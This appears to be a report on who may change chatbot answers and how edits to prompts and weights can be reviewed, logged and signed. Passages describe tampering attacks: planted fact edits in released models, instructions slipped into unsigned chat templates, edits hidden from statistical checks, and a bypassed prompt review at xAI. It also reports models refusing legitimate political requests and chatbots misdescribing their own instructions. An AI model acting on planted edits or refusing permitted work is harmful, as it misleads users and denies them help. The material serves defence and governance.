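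*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the 885,279 articles that Grokipedia had at launch with English Wikipedia. The Grokipedia articles that carried Wikipedia's open licence were on average 90% similar to the corresponding Wikipedia articles. Overall, Grokipedia's articles were longer than Wikipedia's and cited about twice as many sources. They relied more on academic work, government websites and content from users, and less on news.

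Grokipedia had more citations than English Wikipedia, but a smaller share of its sources were reliable and a larger share were unreliable. It cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers for an encyclopedia of that size. Part of the comparison used Wikipedia editors' own ratings of sources, which someone who thinks Wikipedia is biased would reject. But the researchers also used separate reliability scores, and few people of any political view would defend Stormfront as a source.

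The evidence on political slant is more modest. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* summarises two earlier studies, which found that both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia slightly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. One study compared 6 pairs of articles and the other 395. Both used Grokipedia's first version. The second version has much shorter articles, so the findings may no longer apply.

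Grokipedia's text is as easy to read as Wikipedia's, but readers who find a bad citation can't remove it themselves or take the dispute to other editors. They have to get Grok to correct it, and xAI can change Grok's prompt. An instruction to distrust a group of sources, like the one added in February 2025, could affect every article Grok writes or revises afterwards. To do the same on Wikipedia, someone would have to win a public argument about the sources and then get thousands of volunteers to apply the result.

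### What a company could copy

Most of Wikipedia's procedure concerns people and evidence, so a company could apply it before anyone touches a model. The rest depends on the kind of edit:

| Wikipedia practice | Prompts, source lists and readable memories | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Public diff of every change | Yes, if the software publishes each change as it takes effect | The company can publish a description, but outsiders can't read the numbers |
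| A source for each disputed claim | Yes | The company can record a source, but the model may not cite it |
| Open discussion before a disputed change | Yes | Yes |
| Declaration of interests | Yes | Yes, but not for strangers who edit downloaded copies |
| Temporary lock during a dispute | Yes | Only on copies that the company controls |
| Revert | Yes | Only on copies that the company controls |
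| Both sides in one text | Yes | Possible with fine-tuning, but not with a single ROME edit |

A strong reason to use text instead of a fact edit for disputed subjects is that critics can argue about the text as they argue about a Wikipedia article. For example, a company could write a paragraph about the Gaza genocide allegation, cite the main findings and denials, and give it to the model whenever someone asks about the subject. The model might still summarise the paragraph badly, so somebody would also have to test its answers.

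Open discussion would be too slow for many corrections. Wikipedia's editors took two months to agree on a title, while a chatbot that denies the capture of a president needs a correction the same day. In urgent cases, Wikipedia lets people edit first and argue afterwards, which works because others can see the change and undo it. A company could do the same with a prompt, as long as it published the change immediately and reviewed it later. It would make more sense to review a change to the weights before making it.

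A company would find it harder to copy Wikipedia's independence. Wikipedia's editors don't work for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they can reject a founder's proposal without losing their jobs. A company could invite outsiders to discuss its model's answers, but as long as it can ignore their conclusions, those outsiders have less power than an ordinary Wikipedia editor. To give them more power, the company would first have to decide whom to include, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no obvious qualification equivalent to having made 500 Wikipedia edits.

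## Who has a claim to change a model's answers

On Wikipedia, almost anyone can propose a change, and editors are supposed to judge it by its sources. Chatbot companies have no such rule, but they also get requests from businesses that build products on their models, people the models describe, governments, and users who dislike an answer. Each group has a good claim to change some answers and a weak claim to change others.

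### The developer

A company that is responsible for its model's output needs the power to change that output, and courts have begun to hold companies responsible. In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had linked the publishers to scams, although none of the web pages they cited did so. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users could check them. Google said it would appeal.

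Developers can also claim editorial freedom. A newspaper decides what to stress, and most people would rather it made that choice than the government. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said a social network's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech. Courts haven't settled whether the same is true of text generated by a model. The Munich court gave the argument little weight because it saw an AI's opinion as "the result of an algorithm" rather than anyone's conviction.

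That reasoning fits an accidental error better than a deliberate change. After Musk promised to fix Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilization, the new answer probably did reflect somebody's conviction. But a company that defends such an answer as an editorial choice admits that it made the choice, so it can't easily blame the algorithm if the answer turns out to be false.

The comparison with a newspaper also leaves out how widely one company's decision can apply. Newspaper readers know which paper they are reading and all see the same page, whereas a chatbot answers hundreds of millions of people in private. Developers also sell access to their models, so a decision made at Google can affect people who use a product without Google's name on it. Anyone who dislikes Grok's answers can switch to Claude, but switching helps them avoid a slant only if they know about it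 and Claude's answers don't share it.

### The deployer

A deployer knows things about its service that no developer could. In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and only the airline could set that policy and say what the right answer was. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot may not have used a language model, but the same reasoning would apply if it had.

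A deployer can also reasonably keep its chatbot to certain subjects. Few customers would object if an airline's assistant declined to discuss elections.

A deployer's claim to change a model's answers gets weaker as the subject gets further from the deployer's own business. People who know that a product runs on Gemini or Grok may assume they are getting the general model's answer, even though the deployer has added instructions they can't see. America.gov's refusal to say who won the 2020 election shows how much this can matter.

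Perplexity, an AI search company, made a much larger change openly. R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had trained further on about 300 subjects censored in China. People can dispute Perplexity's choice of subjects, but the new name makes them unlikely to mistake the model for DeepSeek's.

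### The person described

Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer has an interest in correcting the answer, and usually knows the facts better than the company does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, known as the right to rectification. It also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay.

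The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has tested these rules in two complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024, after ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune (2024) identified the complainant as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It said it could block answers to prompts containing the complainant's name, but that would also block accurate information.

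The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen has no criminal record, but he does have three sons, and ChatGPT named his home town correctly. He complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply. In March 2025, noyb (2025) asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model, and to restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data during the investigation.

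#### Blocking and correcting

OpenAI's reply to Schrems was partly right. A fact edit could in principle correct a date, but such edits are too unreliable for OpenAI to have promised that ChatGPT would always give the right one.

Holmen's case is harder, because the model may never have held a stable false belief about him. It probably had little information about the name and made up a plausible story. If so, an editor would have no wrong fact to replace. Holmen needed ChatGPT to say that it didn't know who he was. noyb's *AI hallucinations* argues that nobody in this position can be sure the false output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. Even retraining wouldn't be enough, since the new model could invent a different story.

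OpenAI has since given ChatGPT web search, and noyb accepts that this may make the false story less likely to appear, but still objects to hiding an error without removing it. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* quotes noyb lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli as saying that companies can't hide false information from users while they "internally still process false information". This is a serious legal argument if the weights contain the claim, but if the model makes up a new story each time, there may be no false information to process between answers.

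Blocking can also do harm. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery that he had helped to expose. Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error, but he never sued. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped in the middle of an answer whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood". The block stopped true statements about Hood as well as the false one, and it affected everyone else with his name. A block is reasonable for a few days while the company investigates, but it is a poor permanent solution.

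#### What regulators have done

Neither complaint appears to have led to a decision. Austria's regulator decided that it did not have sole authority over the birth-date case, and the case went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending 19 months after noyb filed it. The Irish regulator had also taken over the Holmen case by June 2025, according to noyb, and was still handling it in October 2026.

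Lawyers also disagree about whether the GDPR covers such answers. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that an invented statement may count as personal data only if it appears to be factual. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen would probably pass that test, since it gave a full name, a date and a prison sentence.

In May 2024, European regulators' joint task force on ChatGPT took the preliminary view that warning users is not enough. It said that OpenAI's measures helped users avoid misinterpreting ChatGPT's output but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reported. No penalty followed.

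Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mainly over how the company collected personal data and explained its use. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says the fine had been the only final decision by any European regulator about ChatGPT's launch period. But it also says that informal pressure has worked. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training.

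People can also have trouble finding out what there is to correct. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a case in which someone asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training data wasn't indexed by person, and that it could search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but wouldn't find every mention of someone that way. It didn't find the person's address and promised to filter their verified details out of future training. The person had told OpenAI they were still dissatisfied, but the regulator treated the complaint as settled because they didn't reply to its final letter.

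#### Defamation suits

In the United States, people have mostly relied on defamation law, which deals with false statements that damage a reputation. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of such disputes, and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) report how the main cases stood in autumn 2026:

| Case | What the AI system allegedly said | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
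| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | The parties settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Starbuck had committed sexual assault and other crimes | A judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
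| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company, which sells solar power | A federal court returned the case to a state court in January 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, was serving a life sentence | A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 |

Walters lost partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's answer didn't believe it. The court also found that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor harm. In the Keene case, Google likewise argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from reading AI Overviews as statements of fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). That argument is awkward because Google puts the overviews at the top of its search results.

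The Delaware case against Google, which Judge Adams refused to dismiss (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026), may matter more for future corrections. US law requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A company can usually say that it did not know what its model would output. But Starbuck says that Google's lawyers received written warnings on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the suit lists 22 false statements that Google's AI allegedly made after that. Adams held that ignored warnings could be evidence of actual malice.

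The ruling decided only that Starbuck's claims could be true. The court hadn't seen the warnings and didn't know which statements they covered. The evidence also includes statements Google's chatbot allegedly made about itself, such as that it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The theory deserves little weight without support from Google's records, because chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are unreliable.

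If other courts follow Adams, a person who sends a specific, documented complaint will have much more leverage than one who has only noticed an error. Keene makes a similar argument in his amended complaint. He alleges that AI Overviews kept describing him as a prisoner until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google that this was wrong. The summaries probably confused Keene with Larry Hall, a prisoner he befriended for the FBI. A correction would have to separate the two men without removing the model's information that Hall is in prison.

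The person described has a weaker claim when the statement is true or an opinion. Otherwise a politician could use the right to rectification to remove mention of a criminal conviction or a harsh judgement. A complaint can also give someone influence over unrelated subjects. As part of the settlement with Meta, Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI. If Meta's chatbot produced a false statement that Starbuck was at the Capitol, that was a good reason to correct the statement, but it doesn't give Starbuck a better claim than anyone else to decide how the chatbot should describe politics.

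### The state

Governments keep many of the records that settle factual questions, and some of a model's errors interfere with government work. After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok wrongly told users that nine states had already closed their ballots to new candidates. Five secretaries of state, the officials who oversee elections in their states, asked Musk in an open letter to fix the problem, and Grok began directing people with election questions to Vote.gov, a government website. Their request is hard to object to because anyone could read the letter and look up the deadlines in state law, and Musk was free to refuse.

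China's rules go much further. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require these services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the government or damages the country's image. The same article bans false and harmful information. A company that finds illegal content must stop generating it, fix the model through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities.

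An earlier draft of the measures required all generated content to be true and accurate. Under the final version, companies only have to take effective steps to improve accuracy, but the political bans remain. In 2024, a national standards committee also issued guidance telling companies to test their models on at least 500 questions the models should refuse and at least 500 they should answer. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group included questions about China's political system and history, so a company couldn't comply just by making its model avoid politics.

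Much like the GDPR in Europe, the measures require companies to handle people's requests to correct their personal information. By banning damage to the country's image, however, the state is controlling opinion rather than correcting errors. A true statement can damage that image, so a company can't defend an answer by showing that it is accurate.

A demand to correct a fact should fail if the existing answer is true, and someone outside the government has to be able to decide whether it's true. The Munich order meets this standard fairly well. The publishers complained that the statements about them were false, a court gave reasons for agreeing, and Google could appeal. A private phone call from a minister would not meet it, even if the minister was right. Official records aren't always enough to justify a correction, because a government could change its own figures and then ask companies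 to make their models match.

#### Influence without a demand

States can also affect a model's answers without asking for a change. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its content decisions, published a test of ten models from companies including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) covers five countries where the law restricts criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five where people can criticise them freely (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers wrote as a user in Australia and made seven kinds of request, such as for a protest leaflet or a limerick.

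On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the others, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticising the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) notes that such refusals could stop someone in Brisbane from getting help with a protest that is legal there.

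The study doesn't show that any government asked for this. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor says they don't know exactly why it happens. The models may have picked up a bias from their training data, or the companies may have worried about legal trouble. With only five countries in each group, other differences between the groups could also explain part of the gap. The test measured whether models would write criticism, not whether their factual answers were right, so a model that refuses to mock a king may still describe his record accurately.

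The results weaken the argument that users can simply switch to another company's model, at least if most of the ten share the tendency. They also suggest a different problem from the one the US Federal Trade Commission addressed that month in a proposed policy on companies that secretly distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the Commission's concern speculative but the Board's real.

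A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 found that text influenced by governments can affect models built in the US. The researchers asked ChatGPT in English and in Chinese whether China is a democracy. The answer in English was that China is not generally considered one, while the answer in Chinese was that it depends on how you define democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, but they expect governments to try. A developer could reduce the problem by not treating thousands of copies of one official account as thousands of independent sources. That would also change the model's answers, and the developer would have to decide which accounts to discount.

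### The public and independent bodies

If no company or government should decide alone, one alternative is to ask the people who use the models. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers grouped people who voted alike, kept the statements that had support across the groups, and used them to train a small model. In a test of bias across nine social characteristics, this model was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. It did about as well in tests of maths and general knowledge.

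Participants largely agreed that a chatbot should give balanced information that reflects all sides. They disagreed about whether it should put the common good above individual liberty, so the organisers left out statements on that question. That is a sensible way to find common ground, but it gives no guidance on the questions that divide people most. In a similar exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers and compared their views with its rules for its models. It then changed some of the rules, but decided itself which changes to make.

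Both exercises were about how a model should behave. Voting makes sense for that, because the preferences of the people affected are part of the right answer, but it makes much less sense for facts. A vote held a few hours after the raid on whether US forces had captured Maduro would mainly have reflected which voters had seen the news.

The public can still help with facts by supplying evidence. On X, users write Community Notes to correct misleading posts, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. This makes it hard for one side to push through a false correction, but it also keeps most notes from appearing, including some accurate ones on divisive subjects. A company could use a similar system to find errors in its model's answers, but it should not assume an answer is right because people failed to agree on a correction.

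The public could also leave the decision to an independent body, and Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example at an AI company. The Board can overrule Meta's decisions about individual posts, but its broader recommendations aren't binding. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that Meta had responded to by the end of 2025 and describes the Board as a model for governing content at scale. But Turner was writing for Meta, and a response doesn't mean that Meta agreed. The Board also has no power over what the ten models in its study say. Even a binding decision about a model's answer would be harder to carry out than one about a deleted post, which Meta can restore exactly.

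### Which claim is strongest for each request

A company that receives a request to change an answer could start with the kind of answer, and only then consider who is asking:

| Request | Example | Strongest claim | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | A model recommends baking cakes at 450°F | Anyone with good evidence; the developer should make the change, because every product built on the model shares the error | The evidence decides, not the person's importance |
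| Changed fact | A country has a new prime minister | The deployer, which can supply the new fact as text the same day | The source should be one that users can check |
| False claim about a person | ChatGPT calls Holmen a murderer | The person described | Covers false statements of fact, but not true ones or opinions |
| Live dispute | Whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza | Nobody has a claim to impose one answer; the developer has to write something and should let outsiders challenge it | Governments involved in the dispute can give evidence but shouldn't decide |

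In the first two rows, the claimants rarely have anything to argue about. If a developer, a regulator and a baker all have the same thermometer reading, it doesn't matter much which of them asked for the correction. The state has a strong claim in the second row when it keeps the relevant record, such as a ballot deadline, but a deployer can check the record without waiting for the state to request a correction.

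The third row gives one person priority because a false accusation harms that person much more than anyone else. A company should therefore act quickly on a complaint like Holmen's, even if it can offer only a temporary block at first. It should ask for more evidence when a well-known person objects to a claim that reliable sources support.

Developers have the most freedom over how a model describes a dispute, and the least justification for using that freedom without disclosing it. Somebody has to decide on the description, and the developer is the only claimant that always can. The public can help set general rules, such as presenting both sides, but only people who have read the sources can judge whether a particular paragraph about Gaza follows those rules.

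Some people could make more than one kind of claim. Suppose Donald Trump wanted the America.gov chatbot to stop answering questions about the 2024 verdict in which a New York jury found him guilty of falsifying business records. He is the person described, he leads the government, and his administration runs the chatbot. None of this would make the request stronger, because the jury did return that verdict. He could reasonably ask for the answer to mention his appeal.

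## Access controls and audit trails for edits

Once a company has decided to change one of its model's answers, it needs to ensure that only the approved change reaches users and that someone can later find out who made it. Companies already do this for other software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, and FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US federal agencies, requires many of them. Although these controls are meant to protect computer systems and data, they include most of what a procedure for factual corrections would need. No chatbot company appears to have published a full procedure of this kind.

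### From request to release

A procedure for a hosted model could have seven steps:

| Step | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Anyone, inside or outside the company | States the wrong answer, the proposed answer and a source |
| Evidence | A fact-checker with no stake in the answer | Checks the source and decides whether this is an error, a changed fact, a claim about a person or a live dispute |
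| Approval | An editor who didn't make or check the request | Approves the exact change |
| Change | An engineer | Makes the change on a test copy |
| Testing | Someone other than the engineer | Runs tests that the company chose in advance |
| Release | An automated system | Loads the new version only if it matches the approved and tested one |
| Rollback | On-call staff | Restore the previous version if something goes wrong |

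If the fact-checker finds a live dispute, no source can settle it, and the request should go to a slower discussion that includes outsiders.

The tester should ask the target question in many wordings, several times each, and then ask questions that depend on the answer. Questions about closely related facts matter more than general benchmarks, which often miss the damage that fact edits do. The company should set the passing scores before anyone sees the results. If a weight edit fails, the engineer can try adding a line to the system prompt instead.

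FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, which reproduces part of NIST's catalogue, includes controls for testing a change before it is final and for keeping earlier versions. After restoring an old version, staff have to reapply any good edits made since then and clear stored replies.

### Why one person should not be able to do it all

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* gives two reasons for it. A dishonest employee has to persuade a colleague to take part, and a second person often catches honest mistakes the first one missed.

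The division works only if software enforces it, because a review that employees can skip won't stop anyone willing to break the rules. xAI already had a review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025, but somebody "circumvented" it, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

One NIST control uses automation to block every change until the right people have approved it. For a chatbot, engineers would be unable to write to the live servers, and the release system would accept a new prompt or weights file only with digital signatures from both the editor and the tester. Whoever administers that system could loosen its rules, so changing the rules should also require two people.

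FedRAMP requires the automatic block only for Class D, the strictest of the three classes on its list. It doesn't require dual authorisation, in which two people must approve an action, for any class. A FedRAMP certificate therefore doesn't prove that changing a chatbot's prompt takes two people.

Separation of duties also does little to restrain the person in charge. NIST lets each organisation decide who approves changes, and an editor and a tester who want to keep their jobs may both sign an edit the chief executive ordered. The main safeguard is then a record that names the chief executive as the requester.

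### Urgent edits

Some corrections can't wait for seven steps. When ChatGPT denied that the US had raided Venezuela, adding a sentence to its prompt could have corrected it within minutes. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) lets companies make even major changes during an emergency without giving notice first. They must still notify everyone concerned, supply the usual documents afterwards and complete an assessment.

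A chatbot company could let one on-call employee make an urgent edit alone, as long as the system records it and alerts a second person immediately. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* includes a control of this type, called an audited override. An override differs from a bypass like the one at xAI because using it always leaves a record.

The same list includes a control that automatically disables emergency accounts after a set time. An urgent edit could expire the same way, perhaps after 72 hours, unless people who weren't involved in making it review and approve it. Urgent edits should change only the prompt, the search sources or a filter, because staff can read and remove such changes easily. If most of a company's edits are urgent, either the normal procedure is too slow or people are avoiding it.

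### An example of an edit record

Suppose a model trained on text from 2024 still names Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after the German parliament has elected Friedrich Merz. The company corrects the answer with a line in the system prompt. The vote was real, but the company, its staff, the hashes (fingerprints of the files) and the test results below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
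| Question | Who is the chancellor of Germany? |
| Old answer | Olaf Scholz |
| New answer | Friedrich Merz, since 6 May 2025 |
| Type of request | Changed fact, not disputed |
| Requester | A user, through the feedback form; name stored separately |
| Source | The Bundestag's published result of its vote on 6 May 2025 |
| Evidence checked by | Fact-checker 12 |
| Approver | Editor 4 |
| Method | One sentence added to the system prompt by engineer 31 |
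| Hash of the weights | 9f2c…e1b8 before and after |
| Hash of the prompt | 41b7…3d0a before; c83d…7f25 after |
| Target question | Correct in 50 of 50 tries |
| 20 other wordings, 10 tries each | Correct in 198 of 200 |
| "Which party does the chancellor belong to?" | Correct in 49 of 50 |
| "Who was chancellor in 2023?" | Still Scholz in 50 of 50 |
| Tested by | Tester 9 |
| Released | 7 May 2025, 09:12 UTC |
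| Rollback | Restore prompt 41b7…3d0a |
| Next review | When the company releases a new model |
| Appeal | To a panel that took no part in the decision, with a reply within 14 days |

The unchanged hash of the weights shows that the engineer edited only the prompt. The question about 2023 tests for a likely side effect, since a badly worded line could make the model name Merz as chancellor in earlier years too.

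FedRAMP requires a notice of a significant change to include ten items, among them a description, the reason, the effect on customers, and the approver's name and title. It does not require the requester's name or a source showing that the change is correct, which are the most important fields for a factual edit. When Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilization was changed, the requester would have been Elon Musk, and it is unclear what source could have supported the change.

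### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes show that two files are identical. Different hashes don't show how much has changed, so an edit to one fact looks the same as a complete retraining.

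A digital signature connects a file to a person or organisation. The signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone can use to check their signatures. The signer calculates the file's hash and signs it with the private key. A valid signature proves that someone with that key signed this exact file. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* recommends signatures for non-repudiation, which means that an approver can't later deny having approved something unless their key was stolen.

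A signature doesn't prove that a file's contents are true. Mithril Security could have put a valid signature on its edited model, and its answer about the moon landing would still have been false.

An append-only log lets people add entries but not change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. In a simple version, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

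Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. In a simplified example, H multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the new entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 30 and 45 give the hashes 12, 66 and 49. If someone later changes the first entry to 13, the hashes become 13, 69 and 58. Anyone who saved the original final hash, 49, can tell that the log has changed.

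With this toy function, a cheat could also change the second entry to 27, which brings the final hash back to 49. A real hash function makes it practically impossible to find such a replacement.

People outside the company have to keep copies of the latest hash, or the company could rewrite the whole log and recalculate its hashes. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests recording the hashes of training data in such a log before training begins, so that nobody can later substitute a more acceptable dataset. NIST's controls also include storing logs on a separate system or on write-once discs, and requiring two people to approve a deletion. NIST warns that people may tamper with logs of their own actions, so the engineers who edit a model shouldn't manage its log.

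Even a log that looks perfect can omit edits, so the release system should write each entry itself and block any version without one from going live. Outsiders can partly check this with the cheap monitoring that Chauvin and colleagues used. If it detects a change on a day with no entry, the company should have to explain why.

Users of a hosted model can't confirm that the weights they are using match the hash the company published. Special hardware can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, which could help. Until companies use it for this purpose, users have to trust the company or an auditor who has access to its servers.

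### Signing open-weight models

A developer can't apply this procedure to copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The developer can only help those people check that their copy matches the version it released.

In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (April 2025) announced a free tool for detecting changes to a model's files. They developed it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, with Sigstore, a project that makes software easier to sign. The tool calculates a hash for each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The person who downloads the model recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list. If an attacker has altered even one weight, the check fails.

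With Sigstore, a developer can sign a model using an existing online account and a short-lived certificate, so there is no permanent key to steal. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, anyone checking a signature has to specify whose it should be. People who expected EleutherAI's signature would therefore have detected Mithril's edited model. But someone who had already mistaken "EleuterAI" for the real name could have checked for that identity and found a valid signature.

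*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends that developers sign a model as soon as training ends. If they wait until publication, an employee could alter the weights first and the developer would sign the altered version. Developers can also sign claims about a model, such as its test score or how they trained it. They could release a signed edit record with an open-weight model in the same way, but the signature would show only who was making the claims in it.

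Model signing is used unevenly. NVIDIA has signed every model in its catalogue since March 2025. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still have to check signatures manually when a server downloads a model, so many probably skip it.

Developers also often sign a model's weights but not the small text files that come with them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these unsigned files, which include templates for formatting a conversation before the model receives it. An attacker could add an instruction to a template and change the model's answers while the signature on the weights stayed valid. Signing every file prevents this if the server checks them all when it runs the model, but publishers on open platforms rarely sign everything.

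#### Compressed copies

Most people who run a model on their own computer use a compressed copy, in which someone, often not the developer, has rounded the weights to fewer digits. Rounding changes the hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but they could have planted an edit while compressing it.

The solution is to repeat the compression and check whether it gives exactly the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. The original weights and other necessary data were available for 148 of them. But none of the 198 fully recorded the publisher's software settings, so an outsider couldn't reliably repeat the compression from the published information.

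Better records would solve much of the problem. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four collections. When they supplied two settings that the publishers had left out, seven files matched the originals exactly on one common type of processor, and five did on another.

An approximate match between a copy and the original isn't enough. Different computers can produce slightly different files from the same weights, and Liu and Tsai found that a carefully targeted edit could escape a statistical test designed to allow for these differences. An exact match proves that the copy is faithful to the original, so any claim planted in the original will also be in the copy.

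### Certificates for training

Repeating a model's training is much harder than repeating its compression. Huynh and Hardouin pointed out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to get the same weights twice, and that retraining a large model would often cost too much. Mithril's alternative, AICert, records the training as it happens.

Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes how AICert certifies a fine-tuned model. AICert starts a rented computer with known software, hashes the training data and other inputs, fine-tunes the model, and hashes the resulting weights. A virtual version of a security chip stores and signs the hashes, producing a certificate that users can check. If someone edits the weights afterwards, they will no longer match the certificate.

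The certificate shows that particular software turned particular inputs into particular weights, provided the cloud company's virtual chip can be trusted. It doesn't show that the data was accurate. Slocum and colleagues could have obtained a valid certificate for training a model on their invented documents about cakes. An investigator would at least know which documents to ask for, but a hash is little use if the publisher won't hand them over.

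*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) called AICert a proof of concept. It suits a company that wants to show that it fine-tuned a model as claimed. Model publishers with something to hide have no reason to use it unless a platform or customer requires it.

### What hosting platforms could check

Hugging Face limits who can upload under an organisation's name, but this doesn't stop someone from uploading under a misspelled version of it. CoSAI recommends that platforms also check a model's signatures when it is uploaded, and reject it if they are invalid or if the upload contains extra files. Platforms can automate these checks with little effort, but a dishonest publisher can still sign a model that gives false information.

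Youssef and colleagues want stronger evidence that a modified model results only from the training its publisher describes. They also suggest that publishers voluntarily declare which facts they changed and the methods they used. Models with full declarations would get an "Edit Declaration Badge" and a prominent place in the platform's collections.

The badge could make things worse if nobody checked the declarations. A publisher could declare twenty honest corrections, leave out one political edit, and still gain downloads from the badge. A platform could reduce this risk by comparing the declared edits with the change in the weights, though fine-tuning can hide an edit from that comparison.

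### Models that only a keyholder can edit

Youssef and colleagues also propose models that people can edit safely only with a private key. Without the key, an edit would damage the model's general abilities, so the edited model would be useless for deceiving anyone. The developer would keep the key or share it with trusted organisations. Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that such models could be difficult to build, and they don't describe a method.

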